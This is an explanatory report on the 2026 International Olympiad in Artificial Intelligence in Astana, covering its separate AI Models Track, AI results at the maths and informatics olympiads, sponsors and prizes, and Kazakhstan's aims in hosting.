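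IOAI has argued publicly for GAITE, but GAITE's students and their team leaders have said much less about it. The countries' choices are more informative. Of the 29 African countries registered in June, at most seven could have been in GAITE, so at least 22 had chosen the main contest. Even if GAITE grew to thirteen countries by August and all of them were African, most of the continent's teams still competed for medals. The countries GAITE is meant to help seem to prefer a harder contest with medals to an easier one without them, although some may also have wanted the second team.

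Newcomers can succeed there. The Philippines won four medals at its first attempt. According to AlphaGalileo, it was one of 11 newcomers, out of 18, that won at least one silver. The total of 18 looks too low, because the main contest alone had 34 more countries than in Beijing. It may include only newcomers that won medals. The Philippines is a poor example of the countries GAITE is meant for, because it has sent teams to the mathematical olympiad for decades.

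It is too early to judge whether GAITE leads countries into the main contest. The first GAITE teams competed in 2025, so none has reached the five-year limit. In its June figures, IOAI lists the seven GAITE countries separately from the 124 accredited for the main contest but does not say how many have moved up. The ban on returning to GAITE may also delay some moves, because a country that depends on one good coach takes a risk by leaving. If the coach quits, its next students will face the main contest without a coach or hints.

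## The separate track for AI systems

IOAI also set up a contest in Astana for AI systems, called the AI Models Track, or IOAI². An AI system here is a model plus the software that lets it write, run and submit code by itself. The systems were to attempt the students' six tasks during the same hours, and IOAI would rank them separately. IOAI wanted the track to show students, teachers and the public how different models solve such problems, where they fail and what the work costs.

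### Who could enter

Each organisation could enter up to three systems, using open-weight models (which anyone can download), commercial models available over the internet, or unreleased models. At most one system could use an unreleased model. The first system was free, as was the second for IOAI sponsors. Each additional system cost 25,000 euros, about as much as early registration for sixteen national teams.

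An organisation with fewer than 500 employees counted as one entrant. In a larger one, each business unit under its own vice-president or managing director could register separately, so a company with five such units could enter five systems for free. IOAI gave the departments of Google DeepMind as an example of such units. At universities, every laboratory under a permanent faculty member counted as an organisation.

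Each registered organisation could also nominate one person for the track's jury, which otherwise consisted of the International Jury that judged the students. Nominees needed approval from the jury and the Board. The jury could ask questions and propose decisions, but the ISC and the Board made the binding ones. IOAI's rules do not require nominees to step aside when the jury discusses their employer's system or a competitor's.

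### A contest day without human help

IOAI planned to release the day's three tasks on Kaggle only to registered organisations, as the students started work. The organisations had to keep the tasks secret until IOAI made them public. The mathematical olympiad was more cautious in 2026 and gave companies the problems only after the students had sat the exam, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. IOAI's timing means that no system can find a student's solution online, but it gives outside companies the tasks during the contest. Students would have found it hard to exploit a leak because they had to leave their phones outside the hall.

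A human operator started each system with a short prompt that IOAI supplied. The system then had six hours to read the tasks, write code, test it on its developer's machines and submit it to Kaggle, using login details from IOAI. Kaggle ran the code on a standard machine with one GPU and returned the score, which the system could use to improve its next attempt.

Each task allowed 50 submissions, which would take 25 hours to run at the target limit of half an hour each. To use all 50 on even one task within the session, a system needed programs that finished in about seven minutes, unless Kaggle ran several at once.

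During the session, the operator could watch the output and restart failed background services. If the system stopped by itself, the operator could enter one other prompt, again in IOAI's wording, to make it continue. Nobody could debug the code, edit an answer or improve the work in any other way.

The system itself had to write a short technical report on each problem within 30 minutes of the end of each session, so a full entry included six reports. IOAI intended to publish them all for educational purposes. Developers also had to declare what the system used, including internet access, search tools, extra libraries, several agents working together and prompts written by people. IOAI expected them to publish the running time, the cost in dollars and the number of tokens, partly to break ties on quality.

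### Percentiles, pseudonyms and verification

IOAI scales each task's results to the best AI result, then ranks the systems by percentile, roughly the share of the field that a system beats. The rules do not specify the percentiles needed for gold, silver and bronze. Such awards would not mean much in a small field. If IOAI applied the students' thresholds to five entries, three would win an award.

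Organisations were to see their own percentiles within a day of each session. After the second day they had 48 hours to decide whether to appear on the leaderboard under their own name or a pseudonym. Those using a pseudonym were not eligible for a medal, and no organisation could withdraw once it had competed.

The ban on withdrawing makes the ranking more reliable. Entries under a pseudonym still count in the percentiles, so weaker rivals cannot lower a named system's percentile by withdrawing. Readers would not learn which companies did badly, but they would see how many entries there were. By contrast, a company that tests its own model in private can withhold a poor result.

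Because the systems ran remotely, IOAI could not watch the operators as it watched the students' screens. Organisations that wanted a medal therefore had to submit execution records from both sessions. These contain every timestamped model input and output, every tool use, the output of the code and any instructions people wrote beforehand. Jurors can use them to check whether a correction came from the model or the operator. Because the records can contain trade secrets, only the jurors assigned to the verification may see them, and the public has to rely on the jury's judgement.

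### Where the rules and the web page disagree

IOAI described the track in a rules document and, later, in a list of questions and answers on its website. The two differ on several points.

| | Rules | Web page in late July |
|---|---|---|
| End of registration | 15 July | 20 July to express interest, 27 July to register fully |
| Models closed to the public | Ranked, but no award | May enter; no exclusion from medals |
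| Recognition | Certificate, separate from the main ceremony | Medals and an invited talk at a symposium |
| Pseudonyms | Not mentioned | Allowed, without a medal |
| Basis of verification | Public information or confidential disclosure | Confidential execution records |
| Announcement of awards | About six weeks after the Olympiad | Within four weeks of receiving the records |

IOAI had reserved the right to correct omissions and inconsistencies in the rules before the event if this did not substantially change the format. A later deadline is a harmless change of this kind, but the difference over awards matters more. On the web page, medals depend on verification and on using the organisation's real name, so a laboratory with an unreleased model could reasonably have expected to compete for gold. Under the rules, awards go only to models that the public can use and whose results the jury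 can reproduce. The rules probably take precedence, because the web page refers readers to them as the official version.

### No published results

A search of the web, news reports and research papers on 6 December 2026 found no list of entrants, ranking or awards, although it could have missed a recent notice on IOAI's site. In late July, IOAI wrote that several major AI labs had expressed interest, but it did not name them. Expressing interest was not a commitment, so they may not have competed.

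The results are late by IOAI's own timetable. After the Olympiad, IOAI allowed three weeks for further submissions, including entries from the general public, and then up to a week each for preparing the report, the jury's review and the Board's approval. That would have put the announcement at around 19 September, eleven weeks before the search. The reason may be that there were very few entrants, that verification took longer than planned, or even that the sessions did not go ahead.

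### What a percentile leaves out

Even a complete ranking of the AI systems would not show whether any of them beat the students. In the invented example below, the baseline solution scores 0.62 and the best student 0.90. Three AI systems attempt the task in two scenarios, one where their results are weak and one where they are strong. Their points are calculated on two scales, both using the formula for students' scores. The best AI result sets the maximum in the AI track, and the best student's result sets it on the students' scale.

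| System | Weak field: result | Strong field: result | Points in the AI track, either field | Weak field: points on the students' scale | Strong field: points on the students' scale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.70 | 0.94 | 100 | 29 | 114 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.86 | 75 | 21 | 86 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.78 | 50 | 14 | 57 |

The AI track gives the same points and the same order to a weak field of systems as to a strong one, even though all three systems in the weak field are far behind the best student and system A in the strong field is ahead of every student.

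IOAI could settle the question by publishing the raw results, or just the number of students each system outscored on each task. But it has ruled out releasing any score for an individual private system except its percentile. Only IOAI may make comparisons with people, and these must be "in bounded form", a phrase the rules do not explain. Outsiders can run their own tests now that the tasks are public, but such tests become less informative over time because newer models may have been trained on the tasks and their solutions.

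Hardware is another obstacle. Kaggle's standard machine limits only the final program, which has to run on one GPU in about half an hour, so a system can't win just by submitting an enormous model. Before submitting, the developer may use any amount of computing power, both to run the language model that writes the code and to try out different versions. A student with one GPU can do 36 ten-minute training runs in a six-hour session. A system with 100 GPUs can do 3,600 and submit the most promising versions. The track's rules also allow internet access if the developer declares it, while students could open only the websites that the contest rules permitted.

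The track is better suited to comparing AI systems with one another. They face new tasks at the same time, without human help, and have the same number of submissions. But the winner might win because of a better model, better surrounding software or more processors. The declarations of tools and costs could help separate these causes, if IOAI publishes them.

### AI at the mathematical olympiad

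The older olympiads offer much better evidence on how AI compares with school students, because their scores do not depend on who else takes part. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42.

In 2024, Google's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a silver medal, but took two to three days. In 2025, Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold, while five students scored 42, Dawn reported. Google had entered officially, and the IMO certified its result. OpenAI tested its model outside the competition and announced its score first, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

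In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu both reported full marks on the IMO problems. Xiaohongshu said it had submitted its solutions to the IMO organisers for grading and had allowed no human intervention. According to The Standard, the investor Deedy Das also gave the problems to four leading AI models, and all four got full marks. Only seven of the 666 students got the full 42 points.

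An official entry from the chipmaker NVIDIA did less well, scoring 30 points, one more than the gold threshold. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. For each problem, three versions of a language model wrote 384 attempted proofs. Two of those versions then each judged every attempt eight times. If all sixteen judgments of an attempt were favourable, the search ended with that round. Otherwise the system chose up to 16 of the best attempts, added the judges' criticism and produced 192 revised proofs. The process ran for up to eight rounds.

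The search used about 4,800 GPU-hours, or 200 days on a single GPU, while a student has nine hours. The system got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the others. Its own judges had estimated a total of about 32 because they gave too much credit to the proofs for the two hardest problems. A separate panel of AI models later made the same mistake. People therefore need to check model-written reports like those IOAI requested, even when several models agree.

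### AI at the informatics olympiad

At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), contestants write programs for six problems worth 100 points each. A computer runs the programs against hidden tests and gives points for each part of a problem they solve. A score of 500 means the same for a student and an AI system, even if their working conditions differ.

| Year | AI system | Result | Comparison with students |
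|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI | 49th percentile | Just below bronze |
| 2025 | OpenAI | 98th percentile | Behind 5 of 330 students |
| 2026, during the contest | NVIDIA | 535.4 of 600 | Best student 498.27 |
| 2026, by November | Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra | Full marks | Best student 498.27 |

OpenAI achieved its 2025 result in an online track for AI, where it had the same five hours per day and 50 submissions per problem as the students. In 2024, the company had used a model tuned for the contest and a lot of hand-built software. In 2025, it used general models and a much simpler method of choosing among their answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*.

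In August 2026, the month of the Astana Olympiad, an NVIDIA team ran its system on the new IOI problems while the students were still working. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system scored 37 points more than the best student and 174 more than the gold threshold of 361.12. The system had no internet access and kept to the students' limits on time and submissions. The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it.

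For each problem, the system wrote 200 programs, submitted ten that differed from one another and used the scores to write the next 200. After four such rounds, it wrote 1,000 programs, ran them on its own test data and submitted the ten that looked best. In total, it wrote 1,800 programs and made 50 submissions per problem, using up to 760 GPUs. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not involve equal resources. The margin also depends on luck. In five later runs with a simpler version, the average score was 521.72, but the lowest was 495.0, slightly below the best student's score.

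Three months later, such a large effort was no longer necessary. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a leaderboard last updated on 19 November, shows full marks for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the problems from three years, including 2026. The models had no internet access and, unlike students, received no scores while they worked, so they had to decide when a program was good enough. Gemini averaged 24 minutes and $5.31 per problem. At that rate, it would finish all six problems in a contest in under two and a half hours for about $32, while students have ten hours over two days.

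AI has also beaten adults. OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems at the 2025 ICPC world finals for university students, which would have placed it first. It has since beaten every human at AtCoder, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

### The same model can pass or fail

The conditions of a test can matter as much as the choice of model. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averages 49 per cent on the Vals AI leaderboard. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) got full marks on the 2026 IOI problems with the same model. In their system, one agent writes a solution and another, which cannot see the first one's reasoning, checks it against the problem and sends back objections. This repeats until the reviewer has no more objections or the budget runs out.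 The leaderboard's average covers three years of problems, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

In mathematics, *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar example. The model GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points on the 2026 IMO problems with its developer's software and 32.0 with the software that the report presents, which put it above the gold threshold of 29. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2 points.

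*How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (Alarifi and Alam, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 with one answer per run and no feedback. On three older IOI problems, the model scored below the average gold medallist every time and above the average contestant on only one. Students can make 50 submissions and keep their best result on each part of a problem, so this test was harder for the model than the contest is for them.

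A headline that AI has beaten or lost to students therefore means little without the number of attempts, the feedback the system received and the computing power it used. The percentile alone doesn't include this information, but IOAI's declarations would provide much of it for the Astana systems.

### Will AI "never overshadow" people?

IOAI states in the rules of the AI Models Track that AI models "will never overshadow human capabilities, resilience and ingenuity". If "capabilities" means results in contests for school students, the claim was out of date by the time the Olympiad in Astana ended, because AI had matched the best students in mathematics in July and passed them in informatics in August.

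People still had some advantages over AI in 2026. At the linguistics olympiad, whose contestants work out the rules of unfamiliar languages, the official jurors marked solutions from five AI systems. *The IOL-AI Challenge (2026)* reports that the best of them, Opus 4.8, earned a gold-medal score, but three students scored higher. Gemini 3.6 reached silver level, and the other three systems did worse than half of the contestants. These results are weak evidence that AI will never overtake the best students, since the best AI result at the informatics olympiad rose from just below bronze to full marks in a little over two years.

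IOAI differs from these contests in that success is a matter of degree. The closest evidence comes from a Kaggle competition in March 2026, in which entrants predicted which of a telephone company's customers would leave. The winner, who described the work on NVIDIA's developer blog, had language-model agents build 850 models and combined 150 of them. A person guided the agents throughout, which the AI Models Track would not have allowed. The ISC also tries to set tasks that defeat brute-force methods such as combining this many models. AI systems would probably have done well on the six tasks in Astana, given their results elsewhere, but no published score confirms this.

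Contest scores measure resilience poorly and ingenuity only partly. Arguably, a student who finds a proof with pen and paper shows more ingenuity than a system that sifts through hundreds of attempts. That argument was strong in August, when the AI system that beat the best young programmers needed hundreds of processors, but it is weaker now that a commercial model can solve the same problems for about the price of a textbook.

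Organisers have more control over who gets the attention. In 2025, OpenAI's announcement drew publicity to a mathematical olympiad that the company had not entered. IOAI guarded against this by ranking AI systems separately, keeping their certificates out of the main ceremony and ruling that only IOAI could compare them with students. In this narrower sense, AI did not overshadow the students in Astana. Newspapers in many countries reported the students' medals, while no results from the AI track seem to have appeared in the four months since.

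## Sponsors, prizes and what Kazakhstan wanted from hosting

Under IOAI's regulations, the host of an Olympiad pays for almost everything on site, including lodging, meals, transport, halls, computing power and medals. It also covers the jurors' travel if their employers don't. LERAI, the founders' organisation, collects the entry fees and passes up to 80 per cent of them to the host. The remaining 20 per cent normally goes into a reserve fund, and IOAI hopes to build an endowment in the long run.

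The fees can only have covered part of the cost of hosting in Astana, and sponsors and the state had to make up the difference. When registration closed, 103 countries and territories had entered at least 121 teams, 18 of them second teams. These teams would have paid about 214,000 euros at the early rates, or about 334,000 at the late rates. Eighty per cent of that is 171,000 to 268,000 euros, or roughly 280 to 440 euros for each of the 605 students and team leaders. Over six nights, this comes to 47 to 74 euros a day for a bed, meals and transport, without counting halls or computers. Financial assistance for forty countries may have reduced the income further.

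### Who supported the Olympiad

Astana Hub lists the partners without giving any amounts.

| Group | Partners |
|---|---|
| State | Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, Ministry of Education, Astana city administration |
| Local partners | Kaspi.kz, Freedom Holding Corp., Documentolog, Higgsfield AI, Astana Hub |
| Trading firms | IMC, Jane Street, Hudson River Trading |
| International technology companies | Google, Huawei, Galbot, DeepInfra |
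| University | MBZUAI |

Kaspi.kz, which runs a payment and shopping app, was the general partner, and the financial group Freedom Holding was the "diamond" sponsor, according to Время's *Все восемь участников сборной Казахстана завоевали медали на IOAI 2026* (2026). DeepInfra rents out computing power for running AI models. MBZUAI remained a partner although it was no longer the host. Marinova told the newspaper that local companies offered their support as soon as IOAI chose Kazakhstan.

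The known sponsorship sums are for prizes, but sponsors also help teams that could not otherwise afford to attend. When IOAI (2025) announced aid for teams travelling to Beijing, it thanked sponsors for making the payments possible.

### What the sponsors wanted

IOAI's *Sponsors* offers companies a prominent place before "the brightest young minds in AI", networking events and a stronger brand in return for their money. In Astana, the heads of two local sponsors, Mikhail Lomtadze of Kaspi.kz and Timur Turlov of Freedom Holding, spoke on the first morning at the opening ceremony, which the president attended.

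Lomtadze said Kaspi.kz gave its support because the country's future depends on the success of talented young people. The company also works with the local organiser, the Competitive Programming Federation (CPFED), and helps prepare the national team. Anuar Aimoldin, a member of the ISC, told Время that companies come first to appear on the "radar" of the world's strongest talent, and second to contribute to the development of AI. The article also advertises Kaspi.kz's new AI assistant and reads like company publicity, which makes Aimoldin's remark about recruitment the more believable part of it.

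Recruitment is the most likely reason that the trading firms Jane Street and Hudson River Trading supported the olympiad in Astana, even though a 17-year-old will not apply for a job at either firm for several years. Trading firms use machine learning to find patterns in noisy market data, and they compete for people who are good at it. At other events, both firms have described the people they want to hire. On the sponsors' page of BOI 2026, the Baltic informatics olympiad, Jane Street says that it hires "smart, humble people who love to solve problems". Hudson River Trading, an exhibitor at the AI research conference NeurIPS in 2025, was looking for "the brightest quantitative and technical minds".

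In August 2026, Sberbank invited school students who had won at the informatics olympiad to work at the bank, CNews (2026) reported. A senior Sberbank executive chairs the supervisory board of the AI Alliance. After the Astana olympiad, the Alliance's chief executive said its mission was to produce specialists whom businesses could use as "a real human resource".

### Pavel Durov's cups

At the opening ceremony, CPFED's president, Bagdat Mussin, announced that Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, would give every medallist an "Intelligence Cup" with a guaranteed minimum buyback price. Korzhumbayev (2026), in *Durov Creates Limited-Edition Award for IOAI Medalists in Astana*, reported that there would be 240 cups and that the organisers had not yet disclosed the price or the technical format.

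The cups are digital. Durov calls the matching prize for the informatics olympiad an NFT (non-fungible token), an entry in a public online ledger that records who owns a digital item. The owner can keep it, sell it to any buyer, or accept the guaranteed price. Telegram issued 220 cups, one for each medallist, and the organisers sent them out after the event.

Reports give different figures for the total value of the guarantee. Blake (2026), in *Pavel Durov Puts $116K Into IOAI 2026*, gives a buyback value of "over $100,000" for all 220 cups, one per medallist, although the article's first mention of the sum could be read as the value of each cup. Forbes.kz's *Павел Дуров наградит денежными призами победителей олимпиады по ИИ в Астане* (2026) gives a total of more than $106,500.

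Durov (2026) put the prizes for all the winners at "$106,500+" in total and later mentioned a guaranteed $1,000 for a gold medallist's cup. If each of the 220 cups had been worth $106,500, they would have cost Telegram more than $23 million.

Durov does not give the amounts for silver and bronze, but the total makes it possible to work them out. The 37 gold cups account for $37,000, which leaves $69,500 for 73 silver and 110 bronze cups. The only round amounts that fit are $500 and $300:

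37 × 1,000 + 73 × 500 + 110 × 300 = 106,500

The same amounts explain the $116,000 in Blake's headline. If the organisers had awarded all 240 planned cups in the usual 1:2:3 ratio, they would have given out 40 gold, 80 silver and 120 bronze, worth exactly $116,000.

A cup may sell for much more than its guaranteed minimum. Jonathan He, who placed seventh at the 2026 informatics olympiad, sold his for 15,000 Grams (a cryptocurrency used on Telegram), which Durov valued at $20,000. Durov later put the prizes for both olympiads at more than $2 million. That is an average of about $4,900 for each of the 408 cups, ten times the average guarantee in Astana, so Durov must have been using market prices. But one sale by a highly ranked gold medallist is poor evidence of what a bronze cup would sell for, and the price would probably fall if many students sold at once.

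Telegram benefits too, because a story about a school student who earned $20,000 from a digital gift is good advertising for the new Grams wallet that Durov was introducing in the weeks after the Olympiad. Durov also already had a connection with Kazakhstan. The Times of Central Asia's *Pavel Durov's Telegram Launches AI Laboratory at Alem.ai in Astana* (2025) reports that he announced the laboratory in October 2025. Alem.ai later held the Team Challenge final.

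### Bonuses for the Kazakh team

With support from Kaspi.kz and Freedom Holding, CPFED promised Kazakhstan's own medallists cash bonuses worth more than Durov's guarantee. Dollar amounts below use the late August 2026 exchange rate.

| Medal | Guaranteed price of the cup | Bonus for a Kazakh medallist |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gold | $1,000 | 6.5 million tenge (about $14,000) |
| Silver | $500 (calculated) | 4.3 million tenge (about $9,200) |
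| Bronze | $300 (calculated) | 2.2 million tenge (about $4,700) |

The team earned 30.4 million tenge, or about $65,000, for two golds, two silvers and four bronzes. Each of its coaches was to receive another 2 million tenge for preparing medallists. These bonuses probably had little influence on how hard the students trained, because Время did not report the decision to pay them until it reported the results.

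### Tokayev's speech

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev opened the Olympiad on 3 August. IOAI asks every host to bring the most senior officials it can to the ceremonies, such as the head of state, the education minister and the mayor. Tokayev spent much of his speech on Kazakhstan's own plans.

President Tokayev said at the opening ceremony that Kazakhstan had made a strategic choice to pursue digital development, according to Время's *Токаев принял участие в церемонии открытия Международной олимпиады по искусственному интеллекту* (2026). He described AI as an important tool for running the state, the economy and business. In his 2025 annual address, he had set the goal of making Kazakhstan a fully digital state within three years. The government had named 2026 the Year of Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, which he said served this goal. He also said that a new Constitution, in force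 since 1 July, committed the country to innovation.

He also praised the medals Kazakh students had won in Beijing and thanked their teachers. He told the contestants that their knowledge could lead to new solutions in medicine, education and ecology.

Most of this programme existed before Kazakhstan knew it would host the Olympiad. Tokayev set the three-year goal in 2025 and Alem.ai opened that October, while IOAI chose Astana only in March 2026, after leaving Abu Dhabi. The event gave an existing policy an international audience at short notice, which may explain why the government backed the plan so quickly.

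### Aims and results

The government aims to train far more people than the Olympiad could reach. Kemelova reports a national goal of teaching AI skills to one million people, about one in twenty of the country's inhabitants, within five years. They include students, civil servants and company employees. Universities have added AI to their curricula. According to Pokidaev, a separate programme, AI-Sana, is meant to train 650,000 undergraduate, master's and doctoral students. If they count towards the million, they make up almost two-thirds of it.

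The plans for schools are less specific. Astana Hub reported that Zhaslan Madiyev, the deputy prime minister who heads the AI ministry, spoke at the final of a national AI contest about a clear path that starts with a child's first lines of code at school. That contest, for school students, university students and startups, had a prize fund of 25 million tenge, less than the eight IOAI medallists earned in bonuses.

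These are targets, and the target of one million trained people doesn't specify how much each person must learn, so a two-hour online course and a university degree could both count.

Kazakhstan also had some results to show in August 2026. Tokayev pointed out that it ranked 24th of 193 countries in the United Nations' index of electronic government. Pokidaev observes that this reflects the country's established strength in digital public services, while the newer AI strategy concentrates on training and computing capacity. The ranking is therefore little evidence of strength in AI. The opening of Alem.ai and the launch of what Kemelova calls Central Asia's first advanced AI supercomputers are more relevant, but the value of these investments depends on what researchers and companies do with them.

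The medals are the closest thing to a measured result in AI education, but they cover only eight students. The Olympiad brought Kazakhstan a record number of visiting teams and plenty of press coverage. To show that it also helped the country's AI industry, the government would have to find out, for example, whether more students chose AI courses afterwards or whether foreign sponsors opened offices there.

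### Where medallists go

IOAI awarded its first medals in 2024, so most of its medallists are still at school or university, and nobody can yet say how many will work in AI. The best-documented cases are three members of the Russian team in Beijing. HSE University's *HSE Students Win International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that all three enrolled in the same bachelor's programme in applied mathematics and information science in Moscow.

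Danis Dinmukhametov, who won gold, took up olympiads because he wanted to study at a good university and realised he needed serious national and international achievements. He hesitated for a long time between HSE University and MIPT, another leading university in Moscow. Andrey Khlopotnykh, who also won gold, had been entering AI olympiads since ninth grade. Artyom Mazur, who won silver, had started only in eleventh grade, his last year at school. All three said they wanted to do research.

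Success in Russia's national AI olympiad also helps with university admission. In Dinmukhametov's case, the contest may mainly have helped a university notice a student who was already heading for a technical career. Mazur's case is slightly better evidence that contests attract people to AI, because he won an international medal after a single season. But three students are 2 per cent of the 142 medallists in Beijing, and a university tends to write about students who chose it.

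### Do such contests build national talent?

Governments and sponsors hope olympiads will give their countries more AI specialists. Critics can object that the contests reward a few students who already have excellent schools and coaches, and that these students may later move abroad.

Good evidence supports the first objection. Russia's team came mostly from schools with advanced teaching and had intensive coaching. Singapore's eight students came from five schools, including Raffles Institution and Hwa Chong Institution, which are among the most selective in the country. According to NTU Singapore, they had trained with the university's computing faculty since May. A cash bonus or a digital cup for such students rewards work they have already done. Money for coaches is probably a better investment, because a good coach can teach new students every year.

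The large open rounds of the national olympiads are a better argument for the contests, because they introduce some students to the subject. A country benefits from these rounds even if its team wins little, as Brazil's did in Beijing.

It is harder to judge how many medallists will leave. The three Russian students stayed in Moscow for their first degree, but many scientists move abroad later, for a doctorate or a job. Two of the coaches the AI Alliance names are doctoral students abroad: Tatyana Gaintsova at Queen Mary University of London and Nina Konovalova at MBZUAI. Both also hold leading positions at the Deep Learning School in Russia and helped train the team for Astana. People who leave can therefore still help their home country, at least while they keep in touch with it.

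Telegram is a less comforting example for governments. Durov, who comes from St Petersburg, says many members of his team won medals at the informatics olympiad, but the company has its headquarters in Dubai.

Hosting may even have made it easier for Kazakh students to leave. The president wanted to show that the country had a future in AI, while several global partners came to meet students they might one day hire. A Kazakh gold medallist who takes a job at a trading firm will probably have to move to a financial centre such as London or New York. Kaspi.kz has a stronger interest in keeping such students in Kazakhstan. Kemelova cites experts who think Kazakhstan's success will depend less on attracting talent than on keeping it and turning research into products. A week-long contest can't do much about either, since both depend on salaries, laboratories and companies.

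Comparing students near the selection threshold would be a fairer test of the contest's effect than counting medallists' careers. Kazakhstan chose its eight contestants from its 40 strongest candidates, and the ninth was probably almost as good as the eighth. If, over ten or more Olympiads, students who just made the team became AI researchers more often than those who just missed it, the contest would be part of the reason. If both groups became researchers equally often, the contest would mainly be identifying existing talent. The same comparison would show whether a place on the team makes people more likely to emigrate.

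### Singapore 2027

The fourth Olympiad will take place in Singapore from 4 to 10 July 2027. IOAI announced this at the closing ceremony in Astana, giving the new hosts almost eleven months' public notice, compared with nineteen weeks for Kazakhstan. The university NTU Singapore will organise it with AI Singapore, the national AI programme.

Luke Ong, the university's vice-president for AI and the digital economy, said that hosting strengthens Singapore's global standing in AI. Tokayev wanted something similar for Kazakhstan, and a host can achieve it just by running the event well. Ong also wants to bring together government agencies, schools, companies and families for the Olympiad, and hopes that earlier contestants will share their experience and support the technical work behind it.
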